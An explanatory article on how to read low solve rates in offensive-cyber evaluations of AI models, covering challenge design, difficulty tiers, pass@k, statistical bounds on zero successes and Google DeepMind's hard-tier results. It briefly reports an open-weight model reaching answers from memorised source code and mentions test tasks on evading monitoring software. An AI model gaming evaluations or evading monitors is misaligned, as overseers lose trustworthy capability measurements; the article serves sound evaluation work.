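# How to read low solve rates on hard offensive-cyber evaluations of AI models

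## How a hard cyber evaluation produces a solve rate

AI developers and governments test new models on hacking challenges to learn how much a model could help someone attack computer systems, and whether it could carry out an attack unaided. The public usually sees the result as a solve rate, the share of challenges or attempts in which the model succeeded. On the hardest tests that share is often close to zero, and readers may find that reassuring.

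A July 2026 result shows the problem with that reading. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers and governments, reports that an OpenAI model solved 19 of 197 challenges in the company's newest test, just under 10%. During that test, the model also found previously unknown flaws in current mobile phones and in a widely used database server. The way a solve rate is produced, from building the challenges to reporting the percentage, helps explain how both results can be true.

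### From a challenge to a percentage

Many of these tests copy the format of capture-the-flag (CTF) hacking competitions, in which a contestant solves a challenge by recovering a hidden string, the flag. The builder sets up a computer or small network with a weakness and hides the flag where only someone who has exploited the weakness should be able to read it. In the challenges that Irregular writes in-house, the flag is usually a random string, so a model cannot guess it. The model receives a goal, details of the environment and instructions for tools such as a command line.

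The builder then places the challenge in a difficulty tier with others rated as similarly hard. Irregular has five tiers for this set. The lowest holds "strawman" tasks, which only check that the model can follow simple instructions, and the highest holds expert tasks meant to challenge top professionals. If a capable model fails the strawman tasks, something is probably wrong with the test.

A language model only produces text, so the evaluator has to put a harness around it: software that gives the model tools, memory and prompts, and a loop in which to act. The harness in *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024), an open-source test with 15 challenges, connects the model to a simulated terminal and resets the environment after every run, so that no attempt starts from the leftovers of the last. An attempt is one run of a model on one challenge, from a fresh start to success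 or an exhausted budget. The limit is often a token budget, a cap on how much text the model may read and write. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, allowed five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt in the tests behind *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

Under Irregular's rule, an attempt succeeds if the flag appears anywhere in the model's commands, their output or the model's own text. This keeps the score objective because nobody has to judge the quality of the work, but a model that completes most of an attack gets the same zero as one that makes no progress. A refusal also scores zero. OpenAI's o1 models did poorly on 3CB because of aggressive safety filtering, so their low scores are weak evidence about their skill. Evaluators who want to measure capability therefore prefer to test a model without its deployment safeguards,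 as Irregular did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Finally, the evaluator adds up the results, ideally tier by tier, because an overall solve rate depends on the mix of tasks. Only 8 of the 70 tasks in AISI's comparison were at expert level, so a model that solved all the others and none of those 8 would score 89%. The same model would score near zero on a test made up almost entirely of expert tasks.

### Two rates from the same attempts

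"Solve rate" is a loose term that covers two different calculations. Suppose a model makes four attempts at each of five challenges, with these invented results:

| Challenge | Tier | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | medium | solved | failed | solved | failed | 2 of 4 |
| B | medium | failed | solved | failed | failed | 1 of 4 |
| C | hard | failed | failed | failed | solved | 1 of 4 |
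| D | hard | failed | solved | failed | failed | 1 of 4 |
| E | hard | failed | failed | failed | failed | 0 of 4 |

The average success rate is the share of all attempts that succeed, here 5 of 20, or 25%. The ever-solved rate, also written pass@k, is the share of challenges solved in at least one of *k* attempts. With *k* = 4, it is 4 of 5 challenges, or 80%. In the hard tier alone, the average success rate is 17% and the ever-solved rate is 67%.

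An attacker who gets one chance before the defenders notice should care about the average success rate, while one who can retry easily and unseen should care more about the ever-solved rate. But the ever-solved rate is hard to interpret without knowing the number of attempts, *k*. If every attempt at a challenge has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 10%, a model has a 34% chance of solving the challenge in four attempts, 65% in ten and more than 99% in fifty, without getting any better at it.

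The average is limited too, because it doesn't show how solves are spread across challenges. A model that solved challenge A four times and B once would also average 25%, but its ever-solved rate would be only 40%. Its successes would be far more repeatable but would cover far fewer challenges.

Gaps of this size occur in practice. Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of 11 long, multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, an ever-solved rate of 64%, but its average success rate was 28%. It also solved all 22 of Irregular's medium and hard single-objective tasks at least once, but its average success rate on the tasks about avoiding detection was 56%.

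### Who decides what is hard

A tier label can be based on the measured time humans took to solve the task, an expert's scoring of a known solution, or a prediction made when nobody knows a solution.

The most direct way to rate a challenge's difficulty is to measure how long people take to solve it. Cybench, a public test set drawn from four hacking competitions, uses the time the first team took to solve each challenge. Evaluators can also recruit people to attempt the tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes work by Lyptus Research that involved ten security professionals and 291 tasks. Evaluators can use human times to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes at a stated success rate. But human times are expensive to collect,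 and competition times are noisy. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* points out that teams choose which challenge to tackle first, they work in different time zones, and some competitions attract stronger teams than others.

SOLVE is Irregular's own method for scoring a known solution. An assessor who understands the challenge rates four things from 0 to 10: the difficulty of reading the code, the difficulty of finding the flaw, the difficulty of exploiting it, and the specialist knowledge the solver needs. The formula combining the ratings behaves roughly like a maximum, so one very hard step is enough to make the whole challenge hard. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as hard, and higher scores count as expert.

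Irregular checked the method on 16 challenges from a 2023 competition with 2,073 registered teams. The scores accounted for about 83% of the variation in how many teams solved a challenge and 72% of the variation in first solve time, both on logarithmic scales. That is respectable for scores assigned without running a competition, though 16 chosen challenges are a small sample. Irregular also notes that difficulty may differ between people and models. Having to read 50,000 lines of code, for example, is a serious obstacle for a person but perhaps a smaller one for a model.

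SOLVE cannot rate a challenge whose flaw nobody has found yet, because the assessor has to know what the flaw is. Irregular faced this limit with FrontierCyber, the test behind the July result, in which models attack real products with no planted flaws. According to Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026), Irregular instead estimates difficulty before any model runs, using factors such as the programming language, how many people have already searched the product for flaws, how often they found any, and how many steps an attack would probably take. It then compares the estimates with the models' results.

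When a builder plants a flaw in a challenge, a solution exists, so a failure means the model missed it. A real product may have no route to the goal under the test conditions, so some of the 178 challenges that GPT-5.6 Sol left unsolved may have been impossible to solve.

### Why a score can miss the capability

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws on a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". A test only records what the model did during that test. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through better prompts and tools or a larger budget. The Decoder reported that in the Lyptus work, raising the token budget from two million to ten million lifted one model's time horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, concludes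 that a capability claim with no account of elicitation is a claim about a testing configuration.

Contamination, the presence of a test's tasks or solutions in a model's training data, works in the opposite direction and inflates scores. It can be hard to keep out. Irregular gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 open-source code into which the evaluators had inserted new flaws. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. The flaws were new, but a model that remembers the original code can look for what has changed, and cutting off the internet does not remove that memory. (The 80% overstates the help somewhat, because in some runs the remembered code only supported a finding the model had already made.)

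When a score is low, poor elicitation is a more pressing concern than contamination. If anything, contamination would make a low score more convincing, since the model may have seen the answers and still failed.

Even a well-run test can distinguish models only within a certain range of ability. In a floor effect, scores are so close to zero that weaker and stronger models look alike. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the leading models scored near zero on the hard tier of its single-objective tasks until mid-2025, then reached an average success rate of roughly 60% by late autumn. Scores on the easy and medium tiers had been rising steadily, so the models were improving even while their hard-tier scores stayed near zero.

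Saturation, or a ceiling effect, is the same problem at the top of the scale. It occurs when scores are so near the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between models. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (May 2026) reported that two models had succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's narrow suite. AISI noted that it could not have calculated the models' time horizons reliably without the token cap.

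A test's solve rate can rise quickly from zero to 100%. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December that, on one simulated network AISI built, an older OpenAI model failed every run and two newer ones succeeded in every run they completed. When Irregular published *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, some recent models had mostly saturated its single tasks, including the hard ones, but no model had solved any of its new attack scenarios.

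### Tests that outsiders cannot see

Developers turn to outside firms for unpublished challenges mainly because of contamination and saturation. OpenAI and Anthropic both use Irregular's private suite. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), David Slater, a co-founder of Armadin, said his firm had judged public cyber benchmarks "totally saturated" by the end of 2025. Armadin sells AI-driven security testing, so Slater is not neutral, but AISI's results are consistent with that judgment.

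Keeping a challenge private keeps its solution out of public writeups, and so out of most training data. This helps less when the challenge is built on familiar open-source code, as the GLM-5.3 case shows. Commissioning the test from outside brings in specialist skill and lets someone other than the developer set the questions. But the developer still controls the model. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, any of which can weaken elicitation and lower the score.

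Because of this secrecy, readers cannot check whether an unsolved challenge was difficult or broken, whether two "hard" tasks are comparable, or whether a better harness would have changed the result. 3CB is a partial exception, with 11 of its 15 challenges published and 4 held back. Where everything stays private, readers depend on the evaluator to disclose the number of tasks in each tier, the number of attempts, the budget, the harness and the state of the safeguards. No settled standard requires these disclosures. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST invited comments on a draft guide and wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

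### Ruling out, ruling in, tracking change

Developers and governments use these results to rule out a dangerous capability, to rule one in, or to track changes across models. A test that serves one of these purposes well can be nearly useless for another.

Ruling out a dangerous capability requires the strongest evidence. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a developer would have to argue. The developer starts from a specific route to harm, such as a model that lets a technical non-expert attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a trained apprentice. The developer then chooses tasks that stand in for that ability, often CTFs, and shows that the model's help does not bring the non-expert up to the apprentice's level. The argument fails if the developer has overlooked an important route to harm, if the tasks represent real attacks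 badly, or if the testing did not draw out what the model can do. The developer also needs to run enough attempts for a solve rate of zero to put a useful upper bound on the true success rate.

Goemans and colleagues tell developers to begin with the easiest harmful scenarios, because a model that fails those is unlikely to manage harder ones. A hard test cannot support that inference, since a model that fails expert challenges may still succeed at simpler attacks that also do damage. Results on the easier tiers therefore matter more for ruling out a harmful capability than a zero on the hardest tier. Even so, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

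A single verified success, free of contamination, is enough to show that a model can do a task at least sometimes, so the ever-solved rate is the natural figure for ruling a capability in. That success may not carry over to a real attack. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body, notes that CTFs give the model an explicit objective and that simulated networks may have no defenders. It recommends that companies use several kinds of evidence together to decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Nearly all of the Forum's members treat the discovery of previously unknown flaws as a major marker, so a 10% solve rate against real products can matter more than a 90% rate on an old competition set.

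Tracking change over time requires keeping everything except the model the same and using tasks where scores are neither close to zero nor close to the maximum. AISI used 70 of its 96 narrow tasks in its open-weight study so that it could compare the results with earlier ones. Keeping the setup fixed can conflict with eliciting each model's best performance. 3CB counts only the best configuration for each model on each challenge, which is sensible for finding out what is possible, but a newer model may then score higher partly because evaluators have become better at prompting. The rise in scores on Irregular's hard tier is ambiguous in the same way, because the harnesses changed along with the models.

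When the targets are real products, they also change, because vendors patch old flaws and researchers publish new ones. *FrontierCyber*, Irregular's account of its test design, therefore ties each result to a snapshot, which is a dated, fixed version of the challenges, target systems and scoring rules. Runs on the same snapshot in June and September are still not comparable, since a flaw that was unknown in June may be public by September.

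## What few successes, or none, can show statistically

A model that fails every challenge in a tier may be unable to solve any of them, or it may have a small chance of success that did not show up in the test. A short formula gives an upper limit on that chance, based on the number of attempts.

### The largest success rate compatible with zero

Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of success on each of *n* independent attempts. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The larger *p* is, the less likely such a run of failures becomes, so the evaluator can look for the value of *p* at which it would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives:

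*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This value is the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the same formula for small clinical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. When *p* is small, the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − *p* is about −*p*.

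| Failures in a row | Exact bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | not meaningful |
| 12 | 22% | 25% |
| 14 | 19% | 21% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

A single failure rules out very little, since a model that succeeds nine times in ten still fails once in ten. If a model fails all twelve tasks in Google DeepMind's hard tier, with one attempt at each, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate is still above one in five. Getting that bound below 1% takes 299 attempts with no successes.

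The 95% means that if the true rate were above 22%, twelve straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below 22%. The 22% is a one-sided bound, and the upper end of an exact two-sided 95% interval for the same twelve failures is 26%.

Many published error bars use a different formula, which estimates the standard error of a success rate as the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, using the observed rate for *p*. When the observed rate is zero, the standard error is also zero, so the error bar disappears. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that these intervals were generally too narrow. Even with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval,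 a standard correction for small samples, or a Bayesian interval. For zero solves in twelve, the Wilson interval runs up to 24%.

None of these formulas account for whether the test gave the model a fair chance. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers of a "zero events" result to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. In a cyber evaluation, looking thoroughly means eliciting the model's abilities well. If the harness is broken, three hundred failures put a tight bound only on the model's success rate with that harness.

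### Three hundred attempts on twelve challenges

The formula assumes independent attempts with the same chance of success. Attempts on different challenges rarely have the same chance, and attempts on one challenge say little about the others. Suppose a model makes 25 attempts at each of 12 challenges and all 300 fail. Three different bounds follow from that one record, all at 95% confidence:

| Quantity | Upper bound |
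|---|---|
| Average success rate over these 12 challenges | 1% |
| Chance per attempt on any one of them | 11% |
| Share of other, similar challenges the model would solve at least once in 25 attempts | 22% |

The last row applies to attacks outside the test, and its sample size is 12. It also assumes that the 12 challenges are a random draw from the wider class, which is generous because builders choose their challenges deliberately. If an evaluator made 300 attempts on a single challenge, they would learn a lot about that challenge, but the bound for other challenges would be 95%.

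Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how strongly repeated attempts at the same problem resemble each other. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. The typical correlation (ρ) between runs on the same problem was 0.74. Treating *R* runs per problem as independent understates the variance of the score by a factor of 1 + (*R* − 1)ρ. For five runs that factor is about 4, so the error bars are about half as wide as they should be for predicting performance on new problems.

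The same correlation would make the 300 attempts above about as informative as 16 independent ones. Adding more attempts would barely help, because the equivalent number of independent attempts can never exceed 12/0.74, or roughly 16. This is only an illustration, since Zhou and colleagues studied short coding problems with the randomness in the models' output set low. Long cyber attacks probably vary more from one attempt to the next. GPT-5.6 Sol's two solve rates on Irregular's attack scenarios could not be so far apart if every attempt at a given scenario had the same result.

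Pooling attempts can also overstate the uncertainty. If an evaluator only wants to know how well a model does on this fixed set of problems, differences in their difficulty are not a source of error. Zhou and colleagues found that the pooled interval was about twice as wide as necessary in this case. An evaluator therefore has to decide what the error bar should measure before calculating it.

For a fixed budget, Zhou and colleagues advise two or three runs per problem to learn how much the results vary, then spending the rest on new problems. But they estimate that five runs per problem would be best if building a problem cost about 88 times as much as one run. Experts take a long time to build hard cyber challenges, so several attempts at each can be a sensible use of money.

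Evaluators can also divide the runs unevenly among tasks. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026), a method for doing this with 1,100 runs on coding tasks gave narrower error bars than an even split for 15 of 16 model configurations.

### Small chances, repeated

Repeated attempts can also reveal rare successes. A model with a 2% chance of success on each attempt will fail 12 times in a row 78% of the time, so a short test will usually record no successes. The model's chance of succeeding at least once is 18% over 10 attempts and 87% over 100.

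After *n* failures on a challenge, the chance of at least one success in the next *B* attempts could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(*B*/*n*), at 95% confidence. After 300 failures in a row, for example, the chance of a success in the next 100 attempts could be as high as 63%. Lowering that upper bound to below 5% would take about 5,800 failures.

These calculations again assume independent attempts. If a model fails because it lacks an essential piece of knowledge, it may keep failing however many times it tries. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better than the formula predicts.

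### How much a very hard task reveals

Item response theory, which researchers developed for human exams, puts a number on the floor effect by placing models and tasks on one scale. In the two-parameter form that *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) applies to AI agents, the chance that a model solves a task is:

*p* = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the model's ability and *b* is the task's difficulty. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. The discrimination, *a*, sets how steeply that chance rises as ability passes difficulty.

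The information that one attempt provides about θ is *a*²*p*(1 − *p*). More information means a more precise estimate, with a standard error of roughly one over the square root of the total. With *a* set to 1, the values are:

| Chance of solving the task | Information | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 100% |
| 20% | 0.160 | 64% |
| 10% | 0.090 | 36% |
| 2% | 0.020 | 8% |

A task that the model solves 2% of the time gives about a thirteenth as much information about the model's ability as one that it solves half the time, so twelve of the harder tasks together give slightly less than one of the easier ones. This is because a real improvement barely changes the results on the harder tasks. If ability rises by one unit, a 2% chance of success becomes about 5%, and the expected number of solves on twelve tasks rises from 0.2 to 0.6. On twelve tasks that started at 50%, the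 same improvement would raise the expected number from 6 to almost 9.

A task that the model solves 98% of the time provides as little information about its ability as one it solves 2% of the time. But a suite still needs tasks both easier and harder than the model's level. Failures alone only set an upper bound on ability. If a model fails every task, the fit keeps improving as the ability parameter θ falls, so no finite estimate exists. Successes on easier tasks provide the lower bound. Harder tasks leave room for the next model to improve, and they become more informative as models approach their level of difficulty.

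*CWE-bench* (2026), a defence-focused test of security agents, shows such a spread. It fitted a simpler version of the curve, with the same steepness for every task, to four attempts by each agent at each of 250 tasks. It estimated that the strongest agent would solve each of 66 tasks less than half the time, with an uncertainty range of 48 to 78 tasks.

Difficulty estimated this way can differ from the builder's label. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Cybench* compiles the results of eight models on the test's 40 challenges. Two challenges, both labeled difficulty 0, have average scores of 3% and 69%, counting partial progress. A tier built from labels may therefore contain tasks that differ widely in how hard they are for a given model.

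*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) notes that a fitted estimate of a task's difficulty can also reflect factors such as whether the task is feasible, and that a fitted estimate of a model's ability can also reflect the quality of the harness. An impossible task then looks like an extremely hard one. The fitting method also usually assumes that one ability drives the results and that, given this ability, success on one task is independent of success on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that the independence assumption can be a problem for some AI tests. In cyber tests, it would fail if several challenges depended on the same trick.

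### Comparing a model with its successor

Small tiers also make progress hard to detect. Suppose an older model solves none of 12 hard tasks and its successor solves some of them, with one attempt per task. Given the total number of solves, Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would divide them between the two models at least this unevenly. If the successor solves four tasks, the two-sided *p*-value is 0.093. It needs to solve five to bring the value below the usual threshold of 0.05, to 0.037.

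A successor with a true success rate of 30% would reach the five solves needed for significance only 28% of the time, even if the older model stayed at zero. With a true rate of 50%, it would reach five about 81% of the time. A result of "no significant improvement" on a tier of this size is therefore weak evidence that nothing improved.

The threshold partly reflects the choice of test. Bowyer and colleagues found that Fisher's test is overly cautious with small samples, and they prefer a Bayesian comparison. If every success rate is treated as equally likely beforehand, a change from zero to four solves gives a 98% probability that the newer model has the higher rate. But evaluators should not choose a test or a tier because it gives the answer they want. With five independent tiers and no real change, the chance that at least one *p*-value falls below 0.05 can be as high as 23%. *evalci*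 (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, adjusts the *p*-values across all the comparisons to correct for this.

If the successor solves one of the twelve, Fisher's test gives a *p*-value of 1, so there is no statistical evidence of improvement. One verified solve still shows that the model can do that task, but a result of one in twelve is compatible with any success rate from 0.2% to 38%.

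When both models attempt the same tasks, the evaluator should compare them task by task. Suppose the older model solves 8 of 20 tasks and the newer one solves 14. Fisher's test ignores which tasks each model solved and gives a *p*-value of 0.11. If the newer model solved the same 8 and 6 more, an exact paired test, which uses only the tasks where their results differ, gives 0.03. If it instead failed 4 of those 8 and solved 10 others, the totals would be the same but the paired *p*-value would be 0.18.

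Comparing two models task by task removes the effect of shared difficulty, because a task that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting these paired differences with their standard errors. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Wang showed in 2025 that paired analysis can be several times more powerful than comparing averages.

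This advantage disappears if the older model failed every task, because there is no pattern of successes to match. The exact paired test would then require six new solves on the twelve-task tier rather than five. Pairing helps most on tiers where both models solve some tasks and fail others.

### Estimating success that is too rare to see

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to estimate success rates too low to measure directly. The first, the milestone method, divides a task into steps that the model must complete in order. The evaluator starts the model at the beginning of each step, as if it had completed the earlier ones, and measures how often it completes that step. Multiplying the step rates gives an estimate for the whole task. If a task has three steps and the model completes each 20% of the time, the estimate for the whole task is 0.8%. At that rate,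 direct testing would need 125 attempts on average to produce one success, while testing a single step would need only about five.

In the second method, expert best-of-N, the model generates several possible continuations at each step, and the evaluator ranks them from most to least probable according to the model. A human expert then chooses the first one that seems likely to make progress. A choice further down the list gives the model more help, so it lowers the estimated success rate more. Choosing the continuation in position *i* multiplies the estimate by 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)), which halves it for the first position and divides it by six for the second.

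Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested both methods on ten multi-step tasks, such as debugging a program or solving a chain of puzzles. They measured the actual success rate by running GPT-4o or the weaker GPT-3.5 on each task 100 times from start to finish. For the milestone method, they also sampled each step 100 times.

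When they counted a full run as successful only if the model completed every milestone in the prescribed order, the milestone estimates were good. Only one of the ten actual rates fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval. When they counted any run with a correct final answer, the milestone estimate was too low on all ten tasks, and seven of the actual rates fell outside the interval. Some results from this second comparison were:

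| Task | Actual success rate | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of puzzles in text files | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Calculation about a refrigerant | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Repeated doubling of a number | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |
| Editing and running a script | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The milestone method misses successes that take another route or skip a prescribed step. The researchers chose highly sequential tasks, which should have suited the method, and they expect the problem to be worse in complex work with many possible routes, which a real attack would often involve. Their forum post, *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods*, sets aside the related golden-solution method for a similar reason. That method considers only one of many possible paths, so its estimate is a lower bound that could be far below the true rate.

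Expert best-of-N fails for a simpler reason, because choosing the first continuation halves the estimate even when nearly every continuation would work. The doubling task has eight milestones, and halving eight times gives 0.4%, although the model succeeded 96% of the time. Højmark and colleagues point out that no later correction can fix this error, because adding trivial steps to an easy task would eventually give it the same expert-help score as a hard one while leaving its actual success rate almost unchanged.

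Both errors make it easier to wrongly rule out a capability. However, the test was small, and none of its ten tasks was a hacking challenge. Only the script-editing task had an actual success rate below 25%, so the study provides little evidence of how accurate the methods are when successes are rare, which is the case they were designed for. It provides stronger evidence that the assumptions behind both methods can fail even on simple tasks.

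When a model fails at every milestone, what the record shows about risk also depends on whether the model keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a Google DeepMind record with ten failures at each of four milestones. It calculated how many tries an attacker could make before the record no longer supported a claim, at 97.5% confidence, that the risk of completing the whole task was at most 1%. Counting each go at one milestone as a try, the answer is 185 if every failure sends the model back to the start, but 10 if the model keeps its progress.

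The gap arises because a model that starts over after each failure needs four successes in a row, while one that keeps its progress needs only four in total. Forty failures are consistent with a success rate of 8.8% at each milestone. At that rate, a model with 100 tries would have about a 0.5% chance of finishing if it started over after each failure, and a 98% chance if it kept its progress. An intruder who retains access to one machine while trying to reach the next is closer to the model that keeps its progress.

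Even these limits depend on two assumptions that the milestone test does not check. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume that there is no alternative route to the goal, and that the model's chance of success at each step in real use, whatever has happened before, never exceeds its chance from the prepared starting point. The results of Højmark and colleagues give reason to doubt the first assumption, and a model that learns from its failures could violate the second.

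## Google DeepMind's fifty challenges: a hard tier that began at zero

The twelve-task hard tier in the examples above comes from a benchmark that Google DeepMind published in March 2025. Google later ran the same twelve challenges on two newer generations of its Gemini models. The results show how quickly a near-zero score went out of date, and what the company concluded each time.

### From real attacks to test challenges

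In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) tried to identify where AI could reduce the time, effort or expertise an attack requires. They divided an attack into seven stages, from gathering information about the target to achieving the attacker's final goal. A stage is a bottleneck if it has traditionally required a lot of time, effort or expertise. AI that makes a bottleneck much easier could let people carry out attacks they couldn't before.

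The researchers analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's threat intelligence group, along with records of past incidents. From these they chose seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and denial of service. They looked for attacks that were common and damaging, and that AI seemed likely to help with. To find the bottlenecks, they studied detailed timelines of past breaches and asked experts to estimate what each stage had cost. They acknowledge that such estimates are subjective.

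Google DeepMind built 50 new challenges with help from outside organisations and based none of them on public challenges, to limit contamination. Some require the model to find and exploit a flaw in a single system, some to complete a task without setting off monitoring software, and some to reach a goal in a small simulated network. Eighteen of the 50 are variants of the other 32.

The difficulty ratings are expert judgements calibrated against public tasks. The set has 2 strawman tasks, 8 easy challenges that a practitioner with limited experience should be able to solve, and 28 medium challenges that take several steps. The other 12 are hard challenges, which require different kinds of insight and can be difficult even for experienced practitioners.

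### The first result

The researchers tested Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental with a command line and a limit of 30 commands per run. According to their results section, the model solved 12 of 50 challenges (2 of 2 strawman, 6 of 8 easy, 4 of 28 medium and 0 of 12 hard) and succeeded in 209 of 1,270 runs, or 16%.

Twelve of the 50 challenges were solved at least once, an ever-solved rate of 24%, with an average of about 25 runs per challenge. The 16% figure is the average success rate, which also depends on how the researchers divided the runs among the challenges. Judging by the success rates they list for individual challenges, an equal number of runs on each would have given an average below 14%, so the easier challenges probably received more than their share of the runs.

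The zero on the hard tier is doubtful. The paper's introduction gives 11 solves instead of 12, with 4 of 8 easy challenges and 1 of 12 hard ones. The paper's list of solved challenges, which leaves out the strawman tasks, agrees with the introduction:

| Tier | Success rate on each solved challenge |
|---|---|
| Easy | 50%, 44%, 44%, 40% |
| Medium | 66%, 10%, 10%, 5% |
| Hard | 10% |

The paper also gives the share of challenges ever solved for each skill: 40% for avoiding detection, 30% for developing malware, 11.11% for reconnaissance and 6.25% for exploiting flaws. If each challenge counts towards only one skill, these rates fit a total of 11 solves (6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16). No way of dividing the 50 challenges among the skills gives 12 at these rates, so one hard solve is better supported than none.

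In the hard challenge on the list, the model had to search a large file system without alerting a monitoring product whose workings it could not see. If a model succeeded in 10% of attempts, there would be a 7% chance that even 25 runs would all fail.

The labels also match difficulty only loosely for this model. It solved one medium challenge more reliably than any of the easy ones, and its success rate on the hard challenge was at least as high as on three of the four medium challenges it solved. The model's successes are less varied than their number implies, because six of the nine listed challenges are versions of two tasks, searching a file system and encrypting one, under different kinds of monitoring.

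### Could the model carry out a complete attack?

Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model lacked the skills to carry out a real attack end to end or to help significantly with a high-impact one.

The bottleneck analysis gives some support to the first part of that judgement. If every route to a goal passes through a stage where the model nearly always fails, the model is unlikely to reach the goal alone. The observed failures also support it. The model often made small syntax errors, which are more likely to spoil an attempt as the sequence of commands gets longer. It also fell back on generic strategies or kept trying slight variations of the same idea. A difficult attack by this model alone, with this harness, does look very unlikely to succeed.

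But "incapable" also covers simple attacks. Suppose an attack has three steps, each about as hard for the model as the easy challenges it solved, and the model has a 45% chance of completing each step. It would complete all three 9% of the time, and would do so at least once in 25 independent attempts 91% of the time. Real targets may not be that easy, but the results don't rule out such an attack. They also don't show what the model could have done with more than 30 commands. Even a true zero on the hard tier would have left an upper bound of 22% on the model's success rate for similar challenges.

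The claim about assistance has less support, because no person worked with the model in these runs. A run that scored zero might still have saved a human attacker hours of work. The paper also describes the model as "moderately effective" at helping attackers keep their access and pursue their goals undetected, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that it could give no significant help.

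In *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, the post announcing the benchmark, Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) concluded that present-day AI models, in isolation, were unlikely to give attackers breakthrough capabilities. But the published result was weak evidence about the best models of the time, because it came from one model, which Google later described as a fast, cost-efficient model for everyday tasks, without the extended reasoning of its newer systems.

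### An alert at six of twelve

Google uses these scores in its Frontier Safety Framework, which Google DeepMind first published in May 2024. The framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Google sets an alert threshold well below each level. If a model stays under the threshold, Google expects no model will reach the critical level before the next regular round of tests. That expectation depends on capabilities improving fairly smoothly.

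Three months after the benchmark appeared, Google's technical report on its next generation of models, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), gave much higher scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 7 of 8 easy challenges, 14 of 28 medium ones and 6 of 12 hard ones, counting a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. Google called the model's aptitude on the hard tier "surprisingly high".

The result passed the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1, which Google defined as enough help with high-impact attacks to cut their overall cost by a factor of ten or more. Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached the level, because the model still struggled with many hard challenges, but that a revised model might reach it within the next few months. In response, Google planned to test cyber capabilities more often and speed up its precautions. Its account of the cyber tests does not give the number of hard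 solves that triggers the alert, so outsiders cannot tell whether six passed the threshold narrowly or easily.

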